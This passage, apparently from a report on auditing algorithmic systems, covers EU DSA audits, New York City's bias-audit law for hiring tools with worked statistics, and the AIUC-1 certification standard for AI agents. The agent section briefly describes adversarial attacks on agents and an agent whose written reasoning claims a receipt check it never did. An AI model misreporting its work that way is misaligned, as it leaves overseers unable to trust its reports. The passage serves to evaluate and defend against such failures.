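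The broadest duties, in Articles 34 and 35, caused fewer problems. In the first round, most opinions on them were positive, with or without comments, and only X received a negative one, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Auditors mainly checked whether platforms had documented a process and linked the risks they identified to countermeasures, which a platform could do while overlooking its worst risk.

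Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* found that the auditors hardly interpreted the law. In its audit of Facebook, the accounting firm EY copied the legal text as its criteria and added Facebook's own definitions where available. For example, Facebook defined "without undue delay" as 72 hours for handling complaints. Under its contract, EY would not provide legal interpretations.

The auditors had some grounds for this, because the detailed EU rules for these audits require them to define criteria based on information from the platform, including its benchmarks. A platform might also object to an accountant inventing legal duties. But Holznagel replies that the Act requires auditors to assess whether platforms comply with the law, and an audit against Facebook's definitions can show only that Facebook follows its own rules. He would have auditors interpret the law even if this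 led to some disagreement between them.

Users have a right to a feed that does not rely on profiling, but campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram did not save this choice when users made it. Holznagel notes that EY raised no objection because it had never worked out what an effective choice would require. In its audit of YouTube, EY expressly gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of algorithmic systems.

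The auditors also withheld opinions where the European Commission was investigating. EY gave no opinion on 14 of Facebook's duties because the investigation might produce contrary evidence. This protects the auditor from being contradicted, but it leaves the public without an opinion where there is already reason for concern.

FTI Consulting, which audited X, did assess the duties under investigation. It reported that it had seen no evidence of robust risk assessments, and it used readability tests to judge whether X's terms were clear. But an auditor who is willing to interpret the law can still get it wrong. Zornetta points out that FTI found X compliant with its duty to give researchers access to data, while the Commission had reached the opposite preliminary conclusion.

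Guidance from a regulator can narrow the gap. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies compared their practices with these guidelines in the third round of reports. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would drive people to less safe alternatives. FTI rejected this reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

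### Would another auditor reach the same verdict?

Researchers could test whether two auditors reach the same conclusion by giving them the same evidence and keeping them from conferring. The DSA audits don't allow this comparison, because each platform has only one audit a year. However, DSA auditors have treated similar situations differently.

Zalando's auditor gave no opinion on a duty concerning bodies that settle disputes outside court, because it could not test the duty before the Commission had published its list of those bodies. Other auditors excluded similar duties from the audit or gave a positive opinion on them, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025). In the second round of audits, the number of ongoing investigations led auditors to give X a negative overall opinion, but to give no overall opinion for Facebook and Instagram.

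Wikipedia had no negative opinions in the first round and the highest share of them in the second. A reader cannot tell from the totals whether Wikipedia got worse or its audit got stricter.

These are different companies, or the same company in different years, so some of the differences may be justified. The Australian nursing home study by Braithwaite and colleagues comes closer to a direct test, though not of AI audits. It found that inspectors could apply broad standards reliably.

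Anyone who runs such a comparison for AI audits will have to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose two auditors each give a positive opinion on 79% of duties, as in the second DSA round, but choose them at random. They would still agree on 0.79² + 0.21² ≈ 67% of duties. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

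If the two auditors agreed on 80% of duties, kappa would be only about 0.4, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The disagreements may also be about the duties that matter most, so researchers should publish the results for each criterion.

### Which changes void the result?

The opinion on the interview tool covers the version, settings and conditions that the auditor examined. Staufer and colleagues recommend that auditors state in advance what would make a result obsolete, such as substantial fine-tuning of the model, changes to the system's components or changes in how people use it. For the 1% limit on cut-offs, the auditor could write the conditions like this.

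| Change | Does the result still hold? |
|---|---|
| The vendor retrains the software that detects the end of an answer | No, even if the new version works better for fluent speakers |
| The employer shortens the pause limit | No, because more pauses will now count as endings |
| The supplier updates the speech recognition | No, unless the vendor shows that the detector does not use it |
| The employer lets applicants answer by telephone | No, because the test recordings do not have the sound quality of a telephone call |
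| The vendor changes the colours on the recruiters' screen | Yes |

The vendor can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the software and its settings, so the employer can check that it still has the tested version. This does not work for the rented speech recognition, because the supplier can change it on its own servers. The vendor therefore needs a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of every update, and should replay the 1,000 recordings before switching to each new version.

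## What happened when New York City required bias audits of hiring tools?

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City Council had passed the requirement, Local Law 144, in late 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection spent more than a year writing detailed rules. Researchers have since studied how auditors turned the law into audit criteria, how many employers published audits and how well the city enforced it.

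### A metric without a pass mark

The law applies to employers who use automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions in the city. An independent auditor must examine the tool for bias every year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the employer must also tell candidates that it uses the tool, what the tool assesses and how to request an alternative. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) adds that the employer need not offer an alternative unless another law requires one, for example because of a disability. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

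The law covers a tool only if it replaces human discretion or "substantially assists" it. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. Suppose two employers buy the same software for scoring CVs. One interviews whoever scores highest. The other gives the score a weight of 30%, a written test 40% and references 30%. The law covers only the first employer's use of the software, although a low score could keep an applicant from being hired at either.

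Auditors have to compare sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of these, such as Black women. They do not have to examine age, pregnancy or disability, so an audit under this law could miss that the invented interview tool cuts off applicants who stammer.

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who advance. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor calculates the scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Either rate leads to an impact ratio:

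impact ratio = rate of the group ÷ rate of the group with the highest rate

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection procedure has an adverse impact on a group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, has called the guideline "merely a rule of thumb".

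Local Law 144 does not adopt this threshold or any other. Under the law, an employer can keep using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.3 if it publishes the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) describes the reasoning behind this design, which was that publicity would push employers and vendors towards fairer tools and help applicants make better-informed decisions about where to apply.

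### From the law to fourteen criteria

Lam and colleagues, who audit tools under this law for the firm BABL AI, derived their fourteen criteria from the text of the law and their experience testing algorithms for bias. Eight of the criteria are statistical, three concern governance, and three concern risk assessment.

The statistical criteria focus on the choices behind the numbers. For example, the auditee must explain what it counts as a positive outcome, because counting interviews instead of job offers may make a tool look fairer. It must also disclose which settings the employer can change and how they affect the outcome. The governance criteria require someone in the company to be accountable for the risk of bias, with enough influence to change the product.

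Each criterion has at least one sub-criterion that specifies the evidence. The table shows the sub-criteria for criterion Q.G, which requires the auditee to disclose the impact ratios, and criterion R.C, which requires an appropriate evaluation of the risks.

| Sub-criterion | What the auditee must show | Relation to the law |
|---|---|---|
| Q.G.1 | Why a group is at a disadvantage, if its ratio is below 0.8 | Goes beyond the law, which has no threshold |
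| Q.G.2 | How uncertain the ratios are, for example with error bars | Goes beyond the law |
| Q.G.3 | How mistakes affect the ratios, if the auditee inferred people's race or sex | Covers a possible exception for test data, since the city's guidance otherwise forbids inference |
| Q.G.4 | Why it left out a group that makes up less than 2% of the sample, with the group's size and rate | Applies an exemption in the city's rules |
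| R.C.1 | How the risks affect several groups of stakeholders, inside and outside the company | Goes beyond the law |
| R.C.2 | A rigorous evaluation that considers, for example, both likelihood and severity | Goes beyond the law |
| R.C.3 | The reasons for its evaluation | Goes beyond the law |

Q.G.1 uses the figure 0.8, but a tool with a lower ratio, such as 0.5, can still meet the criterion if the auditor accepts the auditee's explanation. The auditee might argue, for example, that fewer applicants from one group hold a licence that the job requires. Lam and colleagues do not specify which explanations are good enough, so two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same ratio.

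The risk assessment can also change which statistics the audit should use. In one of Lam and colleagues' examples, the assessment shows that recruiters are much more likely to contact candidates who appear on the first page of the software's results. An auditor who reads this should tell the colleague checking the impact ratios, because the ratios may be measuring the wrong thing.

Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and 51% of the men and 49% of the women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.96. But if the first page shows only the top 10% of applicants, it might include 14% of the men and 6% of the women, for a ratio of 0.43. The law requires only the first ratio, and an auditor would know to calculate the second only after finding out how recruiters use the screen.

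### A large gap or a certain one?

Criterion Q.H requires a test of statistical significance, which checks whether chance could easily explain the difference between two selection rates. Lam and colleagues specify a z-test for samples of 30 or more and Fisher's exact test for smaller ones. If p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups together, then:

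z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

By convention, a difference is significant at the 5% level if z is at least 1.96 in either direction. Consider a small employer that selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women. The combined rate is 34%, so:

z = 0.12 ÷ √(0.34 × 0.66 × 0.02) ≈ 1.8

A large employer selects 50% of 10,000 men and 47% of 10,000 women. The same calculation gives a z of about 4.2.

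| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in each group | 100 | 10,000 |
| Selection rates | 40% and 28% | 50% and 47% |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.47 to 1.04 | 0.91 to 0.97 |
| z | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Four-fifths rule | Below the guideline | Above the guideline |
| Significant at the 5% level? | No | Yes |

The two tests lead to opposite conclusions for each employer. If the small employer's tool treated men and women alike, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. For the large employer, the figure would be about 2 in 100,000.

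An auditor who used only the four-fifths rule might fault the small employer for a disparity that arose by chance. The auditor would not object to the large employer, even though 300 more women would have advanced if the rates had been equal.

Using only the significance test would not be much better, because the result depends heavily on the number of applicants. If the small employer had selected 50 of 125 men and 35 of 125 women, the rates and the ratio would be the same, but z would be 2.0 and the difference would be significant. A small employer could therefore use a badly biased tool for years without a significant result in any annual audit, while a very large employer could fail over a trivial difference.

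Under the 1978 federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, a smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not significant.

A workable criterion would therefore require the ratio and its confidence interval, and would specify in advance whether the employer or the auditor has the burden of proof. The small employer's interval runs from 0.47 to 1.04, so it would fail if it had to show that its ratio was above 0.8, but pass if the auditor had to show that the ratio was below 0.8. The large employer would pass either way, so anyone who considers 300 lost chances unacceptable needs a stricter limit than 0.8.

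The impact ratio can also hide a large difference in rejection rates when a tool rejects few people. If 99% of one group and 95% of another advance, the ratio is 0.96, which is close to parity. But the tool rejects members of the second group five times as often, which would be a serious disparity under a criterion based on rejection rates.

### Few audits, and no way to tell why

In autumn 2023, about four months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for audits as a job seeker might. The students searched a random sample of 391 employers, drawn mainly from those that had recently hired Cornell graduates. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

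The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (5%) had posted an audit. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The sample also contains few employers outside professional work.

The study cannot show whether the 95% of employers for which the students found no audit broke the law. Such an employer may not use this kind of tool, or may have decided that the law does not cover how it uses one. It may also have hidden a bad result, or posted the audit where the students did not find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell whether the missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

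This failure came from the scope of the rules, and better audit criteria would not have prevented it. Groves and colleagues examined 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to remove the words "substantially assist", because employers could use them to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the phrase, and the city kept it. Employers still decide whether the phrase applies, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge that decision.

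An employer that knows the law applies may also risk a fine rather than publish its audit. The fine for a single continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and an audit with a ratio below 0.8 would give the people suing some useful evidence. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for audits of tools within the law's scope and then declined to post the results. Wright and colleagues describe an employer that removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though they could not find out why.

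### Auditors without the data

Between July 2023 and January 2024, Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts who worked with the law. Many of the auditors' problems arose because the law puts all its duties on employers, while the vendors that build the tools often hold the data. The city has little power over vendors based elsewhere. Some vendors refused to share data because they considered it sensitive or proprietary, and non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers also caused problems.

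When auditors did get data, it often lacked applicants' race or sex. Some auditors guessed these from names, although the city's rules forbid it. One client with no gender data assumed that half its applicants were women because about half of Americans are. Other clients had never collected the data needed to check for bias and believed this meant their tools could not be biased.

The rules also left auditors much freedom to choose which data to analyse. One auditor said it would be possible to "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but insisted that they would never do so. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that auditors may leave out data from certain periods as long as the report discloses the omission. The rules do not specify how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect or how they interpret it.

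Some of these problems arise partly from inadequate audit criteria. Lam and colleagues' criterion Q.B, for instance, requires the auditee to justify its choice of dataset, which would make it harder to select only the rows that make the tool look good. But no criterion can help an auditor if the vendor refuses to provide any data. Getting that data requires a legal duty on the vendor, or a contract in which the employer secures access before buying the tool.

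The interviewees also disagreed about the auditor's role. Some advised the clients they audited, while others thought this was incompatible with independence. A few early audits came from another department of the employer. The law has rules on auditors' financial independence but doesn't require them to have any training or accreditation.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit under the law that they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports after hundreds of hours of searching. The search took so long partly because the city keeps no central register, and some employers replaced last year's report with a new one at the same web address. They could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year.

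At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This seems to contradict Wright and colleagues, who counted only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386, or about 2%. Part of the difference comes from the unit of counting. An audit can easily contain 20 ratios, because it covers sexes, racial groups and their combinations. If each had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, the chance of at least one in an audit would be:

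1 − (1 − 9/386)²⁰ ≈ 38%

The rest may be due to the larger and later sample, or to ratios within an audit being related. The same effect would make a pass mark of 0.8 harder to meet for audits that cover more groups.

Missing data makes the published ratios less informative still. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits had more applicants with missing information than with complete information. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could shift the results. If a group has a known applicants, s of whom advanced, and x applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between two extremes:

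s ÷ (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

The lower limit is the ratio if all the unknown applicants belong to this group and the tool rejected them. The upper limit is the ratio if they all belong to it and advanced. Suppose 45 of 100 known Asian applicants advanced, the highest rate for any group is 50%, and the race of 30 applicants is unknown. The published ratio is 0.90, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.15 if the other group's rate stays at 50%.

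Under this assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 across the audits that disclosed enough information. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is unlikely to hold, because the applicants whose group is unknown will not all belong to the same one. When they instead assigned these applicants to groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the share fell to 28%, which is still large for results that employers present as reassuring.

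The city's rules allow auditors to use test data when there is too little real data. At least 16% of the reports used test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores contained no information about how the tool treats people. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group. Lam and colleagues' criteria would require the auditee to justify using test data and explain how it collected the data, so a competent auditor applying these criteria should reject the random scores.

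Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that contains very little information about its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that different companies had posted audits of the vendor HireVue's tools with many identical results. Pooling is a plausible explanation, but they could not establish the cause. Pooling helps when each employer has few applicants, but employers choose different cut-off scores, and a tool that looks fair at one cut-off may not be fair at another.

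Audits often omit small groups. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the sample, which avoids unreliable ratios but mostly affects Native Americans, Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders. Wright and colleagues found that 20% of ratios were missing for this reason. A tool could treat these applicants badly at every employer in the city without any published ratio showing it. Pooling could help if auditors used it to combine small groups across employers.

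Some auditors added their own verdicts. One declared that tools had "passed" even though demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The law does not define a pass, so readers cannot tell what one means unless the auditor publishes its criteria.

In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list problems they found while building software to automate these audits, including the reliability of the data, the groups covered and the impact ratio itself. Their company sells the software, so they have an interest in audits that go further than the law requires, but the published audits independently support these complaints.

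### One violation or seventeen?

The New York State Comptroller, whose office examines how public agencies work, reviewed the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report.

The city relied mainly on complaints. To test how the city handled them, the Comptroller's staff called its 311 hotline, posing as people with complaints about a hiring tool. According to DLA Piper, 75% of these test calls never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

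The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

The 17 potential violations are unconfirmed, and one company could account for several. The city's figure is still hard to rely on, because the department did not use its Enforcement Workbook, the formal procedure for such reviews, or consult the city's technology office. The two public bodies applied the same law to the same companies, and their results apparently differed so much in part because the department did not follow a fixed procedure.

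Both figures also leave out employers that should have published an audit but did not. The department took the names of the 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had searched for published audits, so the list could not reveal such employers. Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave the department no power to look for them on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it.

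In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training for staff, checks on whether employers repeat their audits each year, and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It also declined to investigate every potential violation the Comptroller had identified, though it might look at some of them.

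In January 2026, DLA Piper advised employers to expect stricter enforcement and to have existing audits checked again. Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting Group gave similar advice. Both firms sell compliance services to employers, and DCI had produced a fifth of the audit reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. The promises should make it easier to catch employers with poor audits, but those with no audit still have little to fear unless someone complains. Applicants who don't know about the tool have no reason to complain.

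### Which repair for which failure?

The researchers propose different repairs for different parts of the system.

| What failed | Example | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Auditors compare scores at the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses | Measure disparities at all points in the range of scores, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend |
| Scope | Employers decide whether a tool "substantially assists" them | Cover every tool that produces a score or ranking of applicants, as Wright and colleagues suggest |
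| Data access | Vendors withhold data from auditors | Give vendors duties too, as Groves and colleagues suggest |
| Enforcement | The city waits for complaints | Make employers register an audit before they use the tool, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend |

The city would do better to fix the law's scope before setting a minimum impact ratio. Wright and colleagues would like a minimum, even a somewhat arbitrary one. Without one, an employer risks lawsuits by publishing a low ratio but may face no consequences for publishing nothing. But if the city set a minimum while employers could still decide whether the law covered them, those with the worst tools would have the strongest reason to declare themselves exempt, and the published ratios would come from employers whose tools already scored well.

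Better criteria face a similar difficulty because the law doesn't require them. An employer can comply with either an audit that uses Lam and colleagues' fourteen criteria, with error bars and a risk assessment, or a cheaper one that contains only the ratios. The stricter criteria would cover most applicants only if the city adopted them as rules or employers' customers and insurers began to ask for them.

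Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. The published audits cover too few employers to show a trend, and they probably overstate how fair the tools are. Some employers have stopped using the tools in New York, as Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported. Whether this leaves applicants better off depends on how human recruiters treat them, and the law does not require employers to publish impact ratios for human decisions.

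## How are criteria written for general-purpose models and AI agents?

New York's law covers tools that have a single purpose and are used only on applicants or employees, so an assessor can list who a tool might disadvantage and test whether it does. A general-purpose model can write code, answer medical questions or plan a holiday, and its developer sells access to thousands of companies. Most of the people the model could harm are customers of businesses the developer does not know.

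Suppose the invented pharmacy replaces its chatbot with an AI agent built on a general-purpose model. The agent answers questions about medicines, as the chatbot did, but it can also look up orders, issue refunds, email customers and reorder stock. The pharmacy can still work out whom the agent might hurt, but the model's developer cannot, so the developer needs criteria that do not depend on a list of the people who might be harmed.

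The agent can also go wrong in many more ways than the chatbot. With ten tools, it can make a million (10⁶) different sequences of six tool calls. Most would be pointless, but nobody can test them all.

An AI agent's behaviour also depends on parts that other companies can change. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, suddenly lost access to Anthropic's Claude, which disrupted the service for more than 60 accounts. Even an accurate audit of Belo's product the day before might not have warned its customers of the disruption.

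### Limits on what an agent can do

One way to avoid the problem of the million sequences is to write criteria for what the agent is able to do. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, calls the range of what an agent is permitted to do the "operating envelope". AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response defines the envelope as the goals, tasks, data, tools, limits and approval rules within which an organisation allows its AI to operate.

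AIUC also proposes measuring an agent's exposure. Its indicators include the largest transactions the agent can make, how quickly it can make them, and how long people would need to detect and reverse a mistake. Suppose the pharmacy's agent can refund at most €50 at a time and 20 times an hour, and staff would notice a fault within six hours. Then:

maximum loss = €50 × 20 × 6 = €6,000

This figure holds whether a customer tricked the agent, the model misread an order or an update introduced a bug. But it holds only if the payment system enforces the limits, because the model may not follow limits that exist only in its instructions.

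That difference also affects how much testing the auditor needs to do. A payment system that refuses a €51 refund today will almost certainly refuse the same request tomorrow, so the auditor can inspect the settings and try a few cases. A language model needs more testing because it might refuse 200 such requests and grant the next one.

Limits work less well when the harm comes from something the agent is supposed to do. An agent that recommends a painkiller to a customer with chest pain uses only its ability to write text, which the pharmacy cannot take away, so the pharmacy still needs its outcome criterion for emergencies. A limit on refunds also doesn't stop the agent from emailing a customer's prescription to a stranger.

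### The AIUC-1 standard

AIUC publishes AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents that it launched in 2025 and updates each quarter. The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 active requirements. AIUC has merged two more into other requirements but kept their numbers. The active requirements include 184 statements describing controls, 118 marked "should" and 66 marked "may".

| Domain | Requirements | Control statements | Requirements for third-party tests |
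|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | 27 | 0 |
| Security | 10 | 42 | 1 |
| Safety | 12 | 41 | 3 |
| Reliability | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| Accountability | 15 | 56 | 0 |
| Society | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 51 | 184 | 6 |

Other counts can look inconsistent because people use "control" differently. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* gives 49 "controls" for the January 2026 version, which is close to the number of requirements.

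Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, an interview with AIUC and the audit firm Schellman, lists three kinds of evidence: policies, technical controls that auditors can check by reviewing code, and adversarial testing with thousands of simulated attacks. Only six requirements call for third-party tests, which recur at least every three months. These tests cover attempts to manipulate the agent, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's purpose, customer-defined risks, invented facts and misuse of tools.

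For other risks, the auditor relies on tests by the developer of the underlying model. The results of these tests are the main controls for the two requirements about risks to society, which cover help with cyberattacks and with weapons of mass destruction. This is sensible up to a point, because a company that sells AI for handling refunds is poorly placed to test a model's knowledge of nerve agents. But the certificate then depends partly on the developer's tests of its own model.

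Some requirements are optional, including flagging risky outputs for human review, monitoring risks during use, and letting users pause or redirect the agent. Two agents could therefore hold the same certificate even if users can pause only one of them.

Under AIUC-1, each company defines its own categories of risk, based on what the agent can do and where the company will use it. None of the 51 requirements is to list or consult the people the agent could harm. The pharmacy could do both anyway, and add what it learns to the risks the outside testers examine.

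### An unauthorised refund, from risk to evidence

AIUC illustrates its method with an agent that handles refunds.

| Step | AIUC's example |
|---|---|
| Risk | The agent attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool |
| Control objective | The agent uses only approved tools, within its authority and transaction limits |
| Requirement D003 | Safeguards prevent tool calls from executing unauthorised actions, accessing restricted information or making decisions beyond their intended scope |
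| Evidence of the controls | Authorisation settings, transaction limits and records of tool calls, with human approval of sensitive actions as an optional extra |
| Independent test, under requirement D004 | Testers attempt unauthorised actions, access to restricted data and decisions outside the agent's scope |
| Decision | The report records the acceptance criteria, findings, repairs, retests and residual risk, and the organisation using the agent decides whether that risk is tolerable |

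The two requirements complement each other. A vendor could keep perfect records of an agent's tool calls even as the agent gives money away, but the attacks under D004 would probably reveal the problem. If testers find no way to obtain a refund, the transaction limits still protect the pharmacy from tricks the testers missed.

The requirements set no pass mark, however. The report has to record what the testers counted as acceptable, but one certified agent may have resisted every attack while another failed a few, so a buyer needs to see the test results. For refunds, the pharmacy should look at the result for the worst attack as well as the average, as in the Eticas leak test.

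AIUC argues that auditors should rely on records of an agent's inputs, its tool calls and their results, the permissions it used and any human approvals. It advises against treating the model's written reasoning as authoritative, because that reasoning may not match the steps the model took. For example, an agent could write that it had verified a customer's receipt without opening the file. The standard still has an optional control for logging such reasoning, which can help an investigator decide where to look.

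### Keeping up with changes

AIUC-1 requires companies to decide which changes to an agent need formal approval and who is responsible for approving them. Its examples include choosing a different model, adding or removing safeguards, and anything that changes test performance by 10% or more.

In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC also recommends that organisations reassess an agent after changes to its memory, permissions, data sources or connected tools, or when someone discovers a new kind of attack. The pharmacy might therefore have to retest an agent even if nobody has changed it.

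Repeating the whole audit each time would be expensive, so AIUC prefers to retest only the affected parts if the organisation can show that the rest is unaffected. This is easy to show when the pharmacy lowers the refund limit in its payment system. It is much harder when the developer updates the model, because the same model writes the medical advice, the emails and the requests for refunds. Even one new sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "be generous to unhappy customers", could affect several of these.

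### If the certifier also sells the insurance

Under the process AIUC described in July 2026, AIUC-accredited external auditors assess the controls. AIUC runs the recurring technical tests, reviews the results and issues the certificate.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Zeltser points out that AIUC also writes the standard and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He cites Zack Korman, who argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC earns more if more agents pass, and it can decide how hard the standard is to pass.

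Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which take payment from the companies they rate and gave inflated ratings before the financial crisis of 2008. The comparison is apt because the standard is partly modelled on Moody's ratings, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive. AIUC's investors include a co-founder of Anthropic (Fortune, 2025), and Anthropic's models are an obvious choice for companies that build agents.

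AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would bear the losses from a bad agent they had certified. Rating agencies had no comparable stake in the bonds they rated.

How strong this reason is depends on how much of the loss AIUC would really bear. According to TBPN Digest, traditional insurers back the policy that AIUC issued to the voice AI company ElevenLabs, and Zeno.FM mentions insurance through Lloyd's of London. Suppose AIUC earns $50,000 for certifying a doubtful agent. The insurance brings in a premium of $100,000 and carries a 5% chance of a $5 million claim, so the expected claim is $250,000. If AIUC keeps a share s of both the premium and the claims, then:

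expected gain = $50,000 + s × ($100,000 − $250,000)

With these invented figures, AIUC would lose $100,000 on average by certifying the agent if it carried the whole risk. If it carried 20% and other insurers took the rest, it would gain $20,000. AIUC would have an incentive to refuse certification only if its share exceeded a third. The other insurers would have good reason to demand stricter tests, provided they could judge them. AIUC should publish its share of the risk, because readers cannot assess its reply without that figure.

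Insurance also gives the certifier a reason to care only about harms that lead to claims. TBPN Digest reports that the ElevenLabs policy covers data leaks and financial losses from invented facts. If the pharmacy's agent brusquely dismisses a worried customer and she decides not to see a doctor, she may never connect her illness with the agent. She would then make no claim, and the insurer would have no loss to learn from.

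Zeltser is also concerned that vendors choose their auditor, which may reward firms that promise a quick and easy audit. Another concern is that vendors choose which agent to certify, and the standard does not define "AI agent". AIUC has since proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board, along with a wider one for the whole system around the agent. A buyer still has to check which tools, model versions and data the audit covered. For example, the invented vendor could have certified its agent with a refund limit of €50 before the pharmacy raised the limit to €500.

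AIUC accepts much of this. It discloses its commercial interest, says a certificate should never replace an organisation's own judgement, and warns that relying on a few assurance providers can give many organisations the same false confidence.

Other bodies have nevertheless begun to adopt the standard. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, announced in June that it had added AIUC-1 certification to its public registry. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, partnered with AIUC on what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The review combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established examination of how service companies protect their customers' data (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*,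 2026). The AICPA has experience in regulating auditors, but "business risk" is mainly risk to the companies that buy and sell agents, which is only part of the harm an agent can do to people.

### Faults between the parts

AIUC certifies agents together with their tools and settings, because testing the underlying model alone cannot show whether an organisation has set it up safely. In an August 2026 review, Davis and colleagues found that few audits assess AI in this way. They screened 4,259 documents and kept the 58 that focus on how a system's parts are integrated. Of these, 34.5% produced a pass, a fail or another categorical outcome, and fewer than 5% cited an established standard or certification.

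Davis and colleagues start with the Boeing 737 MAX 8. Two of them crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing had changed the control software without adequate review and without training pilots to counter its errors. Aviation has long had audits for faults like these, which arise between parts that may each seem acceptable. Davis and colleagues sort the places where such faults can arise in AI into three types, and the pharmacy's agent could have all three.

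| Where parts meet | Possible fault in the invented agent | Possible criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Between components of one system | The product database lists a dose in micrograms, and the agent quotes it in milligrams | For 500 products, every quoted dose matches the database in both number and unit |
| Between the system and its surroundings | The agent alerts a pharmacist to an emergency, but the alert appears on a screen that nobody watches at night | In 20 unannounced tests at different hours, a pharmacist responds within two minutes |
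| Between AI systems | A wholesaler's agent treats a question about stock as an order | In 300 exchanges, the wholesaler's agent places no order without a confirmation code |

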